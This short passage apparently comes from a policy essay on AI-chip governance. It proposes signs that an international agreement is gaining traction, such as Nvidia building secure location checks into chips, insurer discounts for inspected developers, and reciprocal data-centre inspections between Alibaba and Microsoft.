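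Companies' spending would also help show whether they have enough incentive to support an agreement. If Nvidia put secure location checks in all its new chips and asked governments to require the same of AMD and Huawei, it would be acting much as DuPont did in 1986. If it kept offering the checks only as an option, the incentives would still be too weak. Insurers could provide another test by charging developers less if they passed outside inspections. If a developer changed how it trained its models to get the discount, the incentive would be working.

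Between countries, the clearest sign would be a state that had refused to join but changed its mind after losing access to chips or customers. Smuggling would have to stay low afterwards, because otherwise the state might have signed only to get the chips. For China, joint trials would be a more realistic early sign. If Alibaba and Microsoft each let inspectors from the other's country check one data centre, and both agreed to a second visit, that would show they trusted the way their secrets were protected.
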